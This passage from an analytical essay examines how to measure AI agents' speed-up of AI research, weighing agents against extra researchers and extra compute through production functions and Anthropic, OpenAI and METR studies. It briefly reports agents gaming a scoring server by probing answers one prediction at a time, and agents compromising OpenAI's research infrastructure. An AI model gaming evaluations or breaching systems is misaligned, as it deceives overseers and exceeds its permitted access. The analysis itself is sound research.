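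Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, fits this reading. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 points above the trend line of earlier models and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months. A commenter took this to mean that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research much. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help, and Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model.

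In July 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5. It judged that the model was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in research ability, was not close to replacing Anthropic's scientists and engineers, and fell below the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

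## The comparison with more researchers

An agent that takes a question and returns a written result a few days later does much the same job as a new colleague. In either case, a manager has to write a brief, answer a few questions and judge the result. By contrast, software that suggests code as a programmer types produces nothing by itself, so we learn its value by comparing the programmer's output with and without it. When agents run whole projects, the natural comparison is with the staff that the same money would have paid for.

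This comparison avoids the main weakness of an arm without AI, where people may have more work than they can finish. One engineer might have needed four years for the 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in April 2026, but sixteen engineers could do them in three months if no fix has to wait for another. Some forecasters already count agents as extra staff. Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today, making progress much faster. How much faster depends on how much the extra researchers add, which is harder to work out than it looks.

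The analogy between an agent and a new hire suits delegated work. When a researcher and an agent exchange messages every few minutes, the agent is closer to a tool, and it still makes sense to compare the same person with and without it.

### Headcount equivalents

A headcount equivalent is the number of extra researchers who would produce the same gain as the agents. Let *Q*(*n*, *a*) be the value of what *n* researchers produce in a quarter with a set of agents *a*, and *Q*(*n*, 0) what they produce without any. The headcount equivalent is the number *h* for which

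*Q*(*n* + *h*, 0) = *Q*(*n*, *a*)

The number of extra researchers equivalent to the agents depends on how many researchers the team already has, the length of the period and the kind of research. There may be no such number if the agents do something in a week that people couldn't, no matter how many worked on it. The formula also assumes that the extra researchers work without AI, but a company hiring today would give them the same agents as everyone else.

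A study that uses researchers as the comparison arm has to decide what to hold equal between the arms. In an invented example, agents finish a project in two weeks for $32,000, with 20 hours of an overseer's time. A researcher working alone without agents would need 16 weeks. Researchers cost $200 an hour, or $8,000 a week.

| Held equal | Comparison arm | How the arms compare |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $36,000 of researchers' time, which is 4.5 weeks | The researchers finish 28% of the project |
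| Calendar time | Enough researchers to finish in two weeks | Eight researchers, if the work divides perfectly |
| Human hours | 20 hours of a researcher's time | The researcher finishes 3% of the project |

The agents therefore do 3.6 times as much per dollar and 32 times as much per human hour, and they do the work of eight people in the same calendar time. A company dividing its budget needs the figure per dollar, but one with plenty of money and too few overseers needs the figure per human hour. Calendar time matters most to anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing.

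Epoch AI asked three leading AI models to estimate how long one experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each change that OpenAI accepted into the public repository for its coding agent, Codex. A small but growing share of contributors' days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates. Three engineers working eight hours each could match a day with 24 estimated hours only if they could split its changes into three parts and none of them had to wait for the others. Some of the changes may also be work that nobody would have paid three engineers to do.

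### Ten people, or one person ten times faster

Serial labour is the same people working faster, and parallel labour is more people working at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why they differ in research. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

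Economic models usually express this with an exponent λ (lambda), so that *N* researchers are worth as much as one researcher working *N*^λ times as fast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls λ a parallelization penalty and assumes it is at most 1. Ten researchers are worth one working ten times as fast if λ is 1, and one working 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast if λ is 0.5.

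| λ | Ten researchers equal one working | Researchers needed to equal one working 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as fast | 10 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times as fast | 66 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as fast | 100 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times as fast | 316 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times as fast | 100,000 |

Forecasters who model AI research have mostly used values of λ between 0.4 and 0.55, and some think there is evidence for values as low as 0.2. These values are largely judgements. With λ at 0.4, a company of 1,000 researchers does as much as 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which is believable, but also as much as a single researcher working 16 times as fast, which is not. The exponent probably describes modest changes in staff fairly well and very large changes poorly.

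Estimates of a related quantity, how strongly software progress responds to research effort, have similar problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers measure labour with imperfect proxies, which can miss people who contributed to the progress or include people who did not, depending on how many fields are counted. Economists have also checked these models only against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than very large numbers of automated researchers might cause.

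Any headcount equivalent depends heavily on the exponent λ. Suppose agents make a team of 40 researchers 1.5 times as productive. To get the same gain from hiring, the team would need 20 more people if λ is 1, 50 if it is 0.5 and 70 if it is 0.4. "Agents worth 70 researchers" sounds far more impressive than "a 50% gain", but both describe the same result when λ is 0.4. With λ at 0.5, ten hires would raise this team's output by only 12%, so agents that cost as much as ten researchers need only a 12% gain to match them.

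Trammell thinks no constant exponent can be right, because a constant exponent implies that a large enough staff could make progress arbitrarily fast. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined it, because somebody has to find, carry out and test each improvement before starting on the next. He proposes a ceiling on the amount of research effort a project can use, and the ceiling rises as people develop better ways to divide and combine the work.

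Agents may have a higher ceiling than people. New copies can start with everything earlier copies know, and they can read each other's code and logs without years of training. If so, λ differs between agents and people, and an estimate for one group is weak evidence about the other. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in the same time. He says the question has barely been studied.

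Human judgement could also limit the speedup. Liang (2026) models work with AI as a series of decisions, some of them so new that a person has to make them. These decisions are a serial part of the work, which extra agents cannot shorten. If they make up a fifth of a project, even infinitely fast agents can make the project at most five times as fast. In Liang's model, better agents reduce the human effort per task, but that effort still grows in proportion to the task's size, and the best team size falls as agents improve. This would reduce the value of hiring in a company that already has good agents, though Liang derives the result from the assumptions of a stylized model.

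The same gain can look very different depending on the unit. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR that gives his own view and not his colleagues', estimates the serial uplift per researcher that this implies. A standard economic model gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, if researchers used to spend half their time on code, the new code is as good as the old, and AI helps with nothing else. His central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most.

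With λ at 0.5, a 2.5-fold serial uplift is equivalent to having 6.25 times as many researchers. For overall progress, Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to raise the serial uplift to the power 0.55, because progress also depends on computing power, which gives about 1.7. The same agents can therefore be described as multiplying headcount by more than six, researchers' output by 2.5 or the rate of progress by 1.7. All three figures fall if AI-written code uses more lines than necessary. The central estimate from METR's 2025 trial is that it needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, and at that ratio Kwa's model gives an uplift of only about 2.

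### How many copies of you?

METR's 2026 survey of technical workers includes a question about serial labour and another about parallel labour. The first is how many months respondents would have needed without AI, which is serial because one person does all the work and takes longer. The second is how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire, which is parallel because the copies all work in the same month.

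METR expected the number of copies to be larger than the number of months, because people working in parallel have to coordinate. With λ at 0.5, someone who would need two months alone would need four copies to finish in one. The answers did not clearly show such a difference. The respondents' work, much of it programming, may divide easily into separate pieces. Or they may have had a general feeling that AI makes them about twice as productive and given roughly that number both times. The second explanation seems more likely, given how badly the programmers in METR's 2025 trial judged their own speed-up.

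METR also screened the answers for carelessness and counted a threefold difference between months and copies as a warning sign. With λ at 0.5, a careful respondent who answered three months should have answered nine copies, which METR would have flagged. This can't have changed the results much, because METR removed only 10 of 359 respondents, each for several warning signs. But a company that reuses the survey should drop this check, because it penalises people who have thought about coordination.

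### Nine agents and two researchers

In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision, two researchers closed 23% of the performance gap and nine agents closed 97%. These results don't directly compare agents with staff. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the two groups had different tasks and resources.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 agent-hours in total |
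| Task | Tune four methods from earlier papers | Find the best method they could |
| Starting point | The published methods | The researchers' baseline code, ready-made training functions and a suggested direction for each agent |
| Feedback | Results of their own tuning | Unlimited submissions to a scoring server |
| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The researchers were setting a baseline, a more limited job than inventing a new method. The agents began from that baseline, so the 0.97 reflects a week of human work followed by five days of agent work. To find out how many researchers the agents were worth, Wen and colleagues would have needed people who could also try new ideas, with the same code and the same access to the scoring server.

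The costs of the two arms happen to be close. The agents' computing and model use cost about $18,000. That would pay for 120 hours of work at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, and two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours. But the $18,000 excludes the hours people spent building the tests and closing loopholes that agents had found, and a researcher at an AI developer probably costs more than $150 an hour. A study matched on cost would have given the two researchers another $18,000 and a second week, and we don't know whether they would have reached 0.3 or 0.9.

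The suggested directions were short and deliberately vague. One agent's was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's was to change the weight given to each training example. A second team of nine agents had no suggested directions, and its agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic reports that this team reached almost triple the human baseline, so at most about 0.69. More than a third of the first team's gain over the researchers, at least 0.28 of the 0.74, may therefore have come from directions that people wrote in advance. Some of that difference could be luck, because there was only one team in each condition.

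Unlimited scoring also helped the agents. Wen and colleagues write that it effectively turned their test data into practice data. Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest run. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

On Anthropic's production model, the agents' method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect their set-up was partly responsible for the small gain, because they tried only a simple way of getting the model's judgements. The researchers' baseline methods might also have failed in production, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better.

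A ratio such as 0.97/0.23 can't be converted into a number of researchers, because doubling the number of researchers would not double the score. The experiment does support a narrower claim about cost. After people had spent a week on a baseline and written a list of directions, agents took less than a week and about $18,000 to raise the score on one well-defined test far above that baseline.

### Twenty-eight researchers without a second try

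Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used more people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for fixing seven kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the seven behaviours. They had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. They described the training method in a web form, and Chen and colleagues carried it out and scored it. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its result.

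For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started with a literature survey written by other agents, saw the score of every method they tried and built on one another's code. On all seven behaviours, their best method beat the best human idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours of searching on average to overtake the best human idea.

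The arms differed in both time and number of attempts, and the researchers cost more. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher cost $150, so a full run of five agents cost at most $960 plus the price of the chips, less than the $1,200 for one idea that took a researcher eight hours. But it would be wrong to conclude from these rates that an agent is 37 times as good value, because an hour spent thinking about a method produces something different from an hour spent testing one.

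The number of attempts probably explains much of the gap. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the average human idea closed 20%, but Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents learned from each of their many attempts, while the people submitted their ideas blind. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine them. They do not treat it as a direct comparison.

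In the same study, Chen and colleagues made a better controlled comparison to measure what a researcher's idea adds to a team of agents. They ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and the two sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving each of five agents a different human idea did not help either. The ideas made the search more varied at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

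This seems to contradict the April experiment, in which vague directions helped a great deal. The August agents used a newer model and first read a survey of earlier work, which may have given them what the directions gave the April agents. The study suggests that, for problems that already have good benchmarks and a large literature, eight more hours of an experienced researcher's time at the start of a project add too little to detect. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless to agents, because the survey consisted of human research.

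### A colleague as the alternative

Unlike the two experiments above, a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble gave one group a colleague and another group AI, although it tested a chatbot rather than research agents. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 of the company's professionals to work on product ideas alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development.

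| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Baseline | +0.37 |
| In a pair | +0.24 | +0.39 |

The figures are improvements in solution quality over people working alone without AI, in standard deviations. A person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, so in this setting AI helped about as much as a colleague. The pair used twice as many human hours, so AI would look even better if we matched on hours.

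The table also shows that a second person improved the result by 0.24 without AI but by only 0.02 with it. If agents have the same effect on research teams, a comparison with hires who lack AI will overstate what a company gives up by not hiring, since its real recruits would join a team that has agents. An AI developer could run the same four arms on research projects, with extra researchers in place of the second person and agents in place of the chatbot. But a one-day workshop is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because colleagues on a long project also catch mistakes, take over when someone is ill and learn from one another.

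### How long the people get

The time limit can determine whether a study finds that AI agents can replace a researcher. In 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the seven research-engineering tasks in its RE-Bench benchmark. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reused six RE-Bench tasks, notes that the people in RE-Bench had access to AI tools, so their scores may be higher than those of people working without AI. This makes them a fair comparison for the researchers a company could hire, who would also use AI, but a poor baseline for measuring how much AI has added overall.

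In 2024, agents did better than people under short time limits and worse under long ones, but this no longer holds for work that is easy to check. METR (2026) found that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas such as finding security flaws or making code faster, but perform significantly worse in other areas. Whether and when people overtake agents now depends heavily on how easily an agent can tell if it is making progress. A study should therefore report results at several time limits and for more than one kind of task.

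### Objections to using hires

If a company takes six months to find and train a researcher, hiring is no alternative to agents that could start this afternoon. For a decision about the current quarter, the realistic alternative is contractors or people from other teams, and moving people means losing the work they were doing before. Over two years the hiring delay matters much less, because the company can hire as many people as the agents' budget would cover, if it can find them. New staff also take up their colleagues' time while they learn, and a fair comparison would count those hours just as it counts the hours people spend overseeing agents.

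Recruits also differ from a company's existing researchers. A company that hires the strongest applicants first will find weaker ones as it expands, and even a very good recruit starts without knowing the company's code. If ten recruits are each 70% as productive as the existing staff, adding them to the team of 40 raises output by about 8%, compared with 12% for ten researchers of average productivity (again with λ at 0.5). METR avoids this problem by asking about exact copies of the respondent, but a company can't hire exact copies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, since their 28 researchers may have been weaker than the best people in the field, who would also have had more time and better resources.

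Extra agents may add less variety than extra people. Trammell notes that copies of one model share their biases, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In Anthropic's August study, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. An agent team that seems to match 20 hires on one project may fall behind them on another where its usual technique doesn't work, because 20 people with different training are more likely to include someone who tries something else.

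Variety may matter less than this suggests for raising a benchmark score. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they scored. When they made the agents more original by rejecting proposals that an AI judge rated unsurprising, the scores were as good or better. But the more original method did worse on one behaviour in a separate test of how the model behaved in conversation.

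Shared errors probably matter more when agents check research than when they search for methods. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could lead people to believe a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. If copies of one model write and review the research, the reviewers are likely to overlook the same mistakes as the writers. A company that replaced half of its reviewers with agents might therefore finish as many projects but catch fewer errors, and a headcount equivalent based on finished projects would not reflect that loss.

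## The comparison with more computing power

Agents run on the same kind of chips that researchers use for experiments. A company that runs 200 agents for a week uses inference compute that could have gone to training runs and tests, and the value of those forgone experiments is the opportunity cost of the agents. If a trial gives some teams agents plus the chips to run them, and gives the other teams nothing, part of the measured gain comes from the extra spending.

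People make the same mistake when they judge each other. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that any given model produces more results with more computing power, so of two equally able researchers, the one with the larger budget will produce more, and others will credit the difference to the researchers themselves.

Some studies leave out the opportunity cost on purpose. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine a company whose AI workers are 30 times as fast as people and run on extra chips beyond its normal supply. This isolates what abundant labour could do, but a real company would have to buy those chips or take them from other work.

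An experimenter can at least give every run the same compute for experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, each run gets 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 120 hours of wall-clock time. One AI decides which experiments to run and a separate coding agent carries them out. Only the chip time that experiments use counts toward the 40 hours, so an AI that thinks longer before choosing uses up only wall-clock time.

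### What agents cost at OpenAI

OpenAI's September account of its researchers' work with agents also shows how much inference those agents use. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median was more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, which are what outside customers pay for the same tokens, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Tunguz, an investor who writes a technology blog, puts the median in late March at $14 a day, so it rose about 40-fold in under five months.

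At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for a researcher's time, an eight-hour day costs $1,600. Agents therefore add more than a third to the cost of the median researcher, and at the 90th percentile they cost over four times as much as the researcher. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour (an invented price), $600 a day would pay for 200 chip-hours, enough for five TasteVal runs.

API prices probably exceed what OpenAI pays to produce the tokens, but the right measure is what the company gives up by using its chips this way. That is roughly the API price if the chips would otherwise have served customers. If they would otherwise have run experiments, it is whatever the company would have learned from them, which is harder to value.

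OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. A researcher with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without agents. OpenAI doesn't say how much its computing power grew, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to Codex.

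Agents have an opportunity cost only if their chips have another use, and OpenAI's restrictions that summer suggest they do. When OpenAI restricted work with GPT-6 Astra in August, other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, as the section on units described. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads it analysed, and that total chip use in those workloads fell by only about 2%.

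Chips don't always move this quickly. On 20 July, after learning that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training jobs ran on. Computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The August figures also count only chips, not the value of the work done on them. The work that replaced the Astra work was probably less valuable, or OpenAI would already have been doing it. A fair charge for agents' chips is the value of this next-best work, which is below that of the company's best experiments but well above zero.

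### Production functions

To set a gain in labour against a loss of experiments, we need a rule for how the two combine. Economists call such a rule a production function. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function, which for research might be

progress = labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

where compute means experiment compute. A 1% increase in labour raises progress by *a*%, and doubling both inputs doubles progress. The exponent of 0.55 that Kwa takes from Greenblatt is a value for *a*, and it leaves 0.45 for compute.

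Suppose, with those exponents, that a team has 100 chips and that agents running on 20 chips would make its researchers twice as productive.

| What the team has | Chips for experiments | Chips for agents | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| No agents, more experiments | 120 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Agents on existing chips | 80 | 20 | 1.32 |
| Agents on extra chips | 100 | 20 | 1.46 |

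A trial that compares the last row with the first would measure an uplift of 1.46 in progress. The uplift is 1.35 against a team that spends the same 20 extra chips on experiments. A company that can't get extra chips should expect an uplift of 1.32. Agents are worth having in all three cases, but using the chips for more experiments would be better if the agents needed many more chips or helped the researchers less.

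The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a fixed, moderate degree. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function lets that degree vary:

output = (*β* × *X*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*) × *Z*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *X* and *Z* are two inputs, *β* sets the weight of *X*, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without more of the other. If *σ* is 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If *σ* is very large, the function is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. Economists call inputs complements when *σ* is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

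The table shows output when one of two equally weighted inputs grows and the other stays at 1.

| *σ* | One input doubles | One input grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 50.5 |

Any *σ* of 0.5 or more gives nearly the same answer for a doubling, but the answers for a hundredfold increase range from 2 to 50. Researchers can therefore roughly agree on what today's agents add to research while disagreeing completely about what millions of them would add.

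### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa's estimate of researchers' uplift at Anthropic, from the comparison with hiring, applies a production function to one person's working time. The inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. With a Cobb-Douglas function, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The exponent is the share of their time that researchers used to spend on code, and Kwa chose a half because it is roughly the median answer people give him.

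In a CES function, the result depends on how much faster each hour of coding became, which Anthropic hasn't published. Call that speed-up *g*. The uplift *U* is then

*U* = (*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*))^(1/(*σ* − 1))

which is also the formula Cunningham uses for the output gain from faster tasks. The growth in code is

*g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ* − 1)

and it has to equal 8. For each *σ*, only one pair of *g* and *U* satisfies both equations.

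| *σ* between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code and other work are complements, researchers who can code faster move their time to the other work, so they could produce eight times the code only if coding had become enormously faster. That speed-up frees a lot of time. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase. Kwa also uses the table to rule out low values of *σ*, since it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code.

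The cancellation is partly luck. Kwa shows that it is almost exact when code has grown by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code per person reached 64 times its old level, raising *σ* from 1 to 1.1 would increase the estimate by about 11%. The method will become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The uplift depends much more on the share of time researchers spent coding than on *σ*, and Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary that share. The uplift is 1.9 if the share is 30%, 2 if it is exactly a third, and 4.3 if it is 70%.

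Kwa gives several reasons why 2.83 may be too high:

- AI may write more lines for the same function. The factor of 1.83 from METR's 2025 trial comes from 10 programmers, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57, and they used much older models.
- AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most, and a version of the model that allows for this gives 2.33 to 2.66.
- People may write code that adds little to research, either because it has become cheap, like the low-value new tasks discussed earlier, or because working with agents is fun.

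Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase, because output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times. If AI also makes researchers' other work just 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central figure of about 2.5 seems reasonable, although it depends heavily on the guess that researchers used to spend half their time coding.

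### From labour to progress

With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra experiment compute, multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 multiplies progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling progress would take multiplying their output by about 3.5. These results depend on the labour exponent of 0.55, which nobody has measured well, and other published figures for it are lower. A summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), puts the exponent on compute at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour. Anthropic estimates that doubling progress would take roughly ten times its staff's fourfold uplift, or about 40-fold, which implies a labour exponent of about 0.19 if the exponent is constant.

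| Exponent on labour | Progress if researchers' output rises 2.83-fold | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.33 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 0.19 | 1.22 | 40 |

This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress, which is the test in its safety policy. With an exponent of 0.55, the fourfold uplift that staff reported would have more than doubled that rate (4^0.55 = 2.14). Staff probably overstated their gains, but the argument still depends on how much labour contributes to research progress, and Kwa notes that Anthropic hasn't published how it reached its conclusion.

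### Can labour replace experiments?

A researcher can make up for missing chips by designing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale first. At some point, though, somebody has to test the idea on a large model. A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, is 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from what companies bought.

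Chips became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per researcher, so that wages took a smaller share of the budget, the two must be good substitutes. If the ratio had barely moved, they would be complements. Whitfill and Wu fitted

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

to 27 observations, each one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got a *σ* of 2.58, so computing power and labour look like strong substitutes.

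Whitfill and Wu then redefined the input as research compute divided by training compute, because research may need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. Training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each chip-hour became cheaper. With this definition, *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

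The same data thus give opposite answers, and neither is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The definitions may differ, but that is a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. A wrong ratio would not matter if it were equally wrong every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

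The estimate of 2.58 also depends on the method. Calculating the price of computing power in another way gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, in the range for complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.7, so 1 can't be ruled out there either.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment rather than data. They describe a company with the same total computing power as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a very large number of automated researchers to make much more. The inference is weaker than it looks, because losing researchers can greatly reduce progress even where adding them achieves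 little. For example, in the CES function with *σ* at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a hundredth reduces output to about 2% of its original level, while multiplying labour by 100 doesn't quite double it.

Before Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how strongly experiments and insight complement each other, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quoted Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate. Later work has not settled the question. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* called the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones and may get better at it. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) covers only the replacement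 of human thinking by AI and leaves the role of experiment compute to later work.

Results from a study of agents with plenty of chips may not hold for a team that has few. If experiments and labour are strong complements, agents will seem very useful in a well-funded pilot but less useful once every team has them and chips run short.

### Counting agents as an input

So far, agents have been a treatment that makes researchers more productive. Economists have another option, which is to count agents as one more thing a company buys, alongside researchers and experiment compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combine the three into a single quantity, research effort, and measure its growth as

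growth in research effort = *S*ₗ × growth in researchers + *S*ₑ × growth in experiment compute + *S*ₖ × growth in inference compute

where each *S* is that input's share of research spending and growth is in logarithms. This is called growth accounting. Spending shares are the right weights if companies spend their money well. If another dollar on chips added more than another dollar on people, the company would move money to chips until the two were equal. When that holds, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by that input's share of spending. A company that doesn't get this balance right still reveals, through its spending, what it believes each input is worth.

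The difficulty is that companies publish few of these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues collected what exists.

| Input | Growth | Evidence on its share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year | About a third of the cost of training models |
| Experiment compute | The supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but its share of total spending is unknown |
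| Inference compute for research | No data | No data |

They therefore assume that research effort has tripled each year, because inference compute is probably still a small part of spending. They point out that this is becoming less certain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't have started above 1%, because it would then have grown to more than all of OpenAI's research compute. We don't know whether it ended at 5% or 50%.

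This gap affects estimates of research productivity. Suppose that researchers and experiment compute both triple in a year, inference compute grows tenfold, and inference accounts for 10% of spending. Research effort then grows 3.4-fold, but a company that left out inference would count only threefold growth. If its algorithms also improved threefold, it would conclude that its research was as productive as before, when productivity had fallen by about 10%.

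The missing share is also needed to judge whether AI's contribution to AI research is enough to sustain faster progress by itself. By their estimate, it would be if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If researchers became four times as productive over that range, the gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

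Cunningham and colleagues also suggest calculating the gain per point by multiplying inference's share of spending by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which converts model quality into the equivalent number of agents. A 9% gain would require inference to be roughly 30% to 60% of spending, but they assume its share is small. The conversion number may be out of date, or staff may have overstated the fourfold gain. The true gain is also probably below 9%, because that figure was calculated as if researchers' output were all of research effort.

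A company could settle this from its own accounts. Chan and colleagues propose reporting the share of research spending that goes to computing power, and they rate this as highly feasible because companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. But the company would have to separate spending on chips that run agents from spending on chips that run experiments. OpenAI's figure of $600 a day can't replace this breakdown, because it is a median at API prices and leaves out both the heaviest users' full spending and what OpenAI spends on experiments.

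### What "AI-attributable" then means

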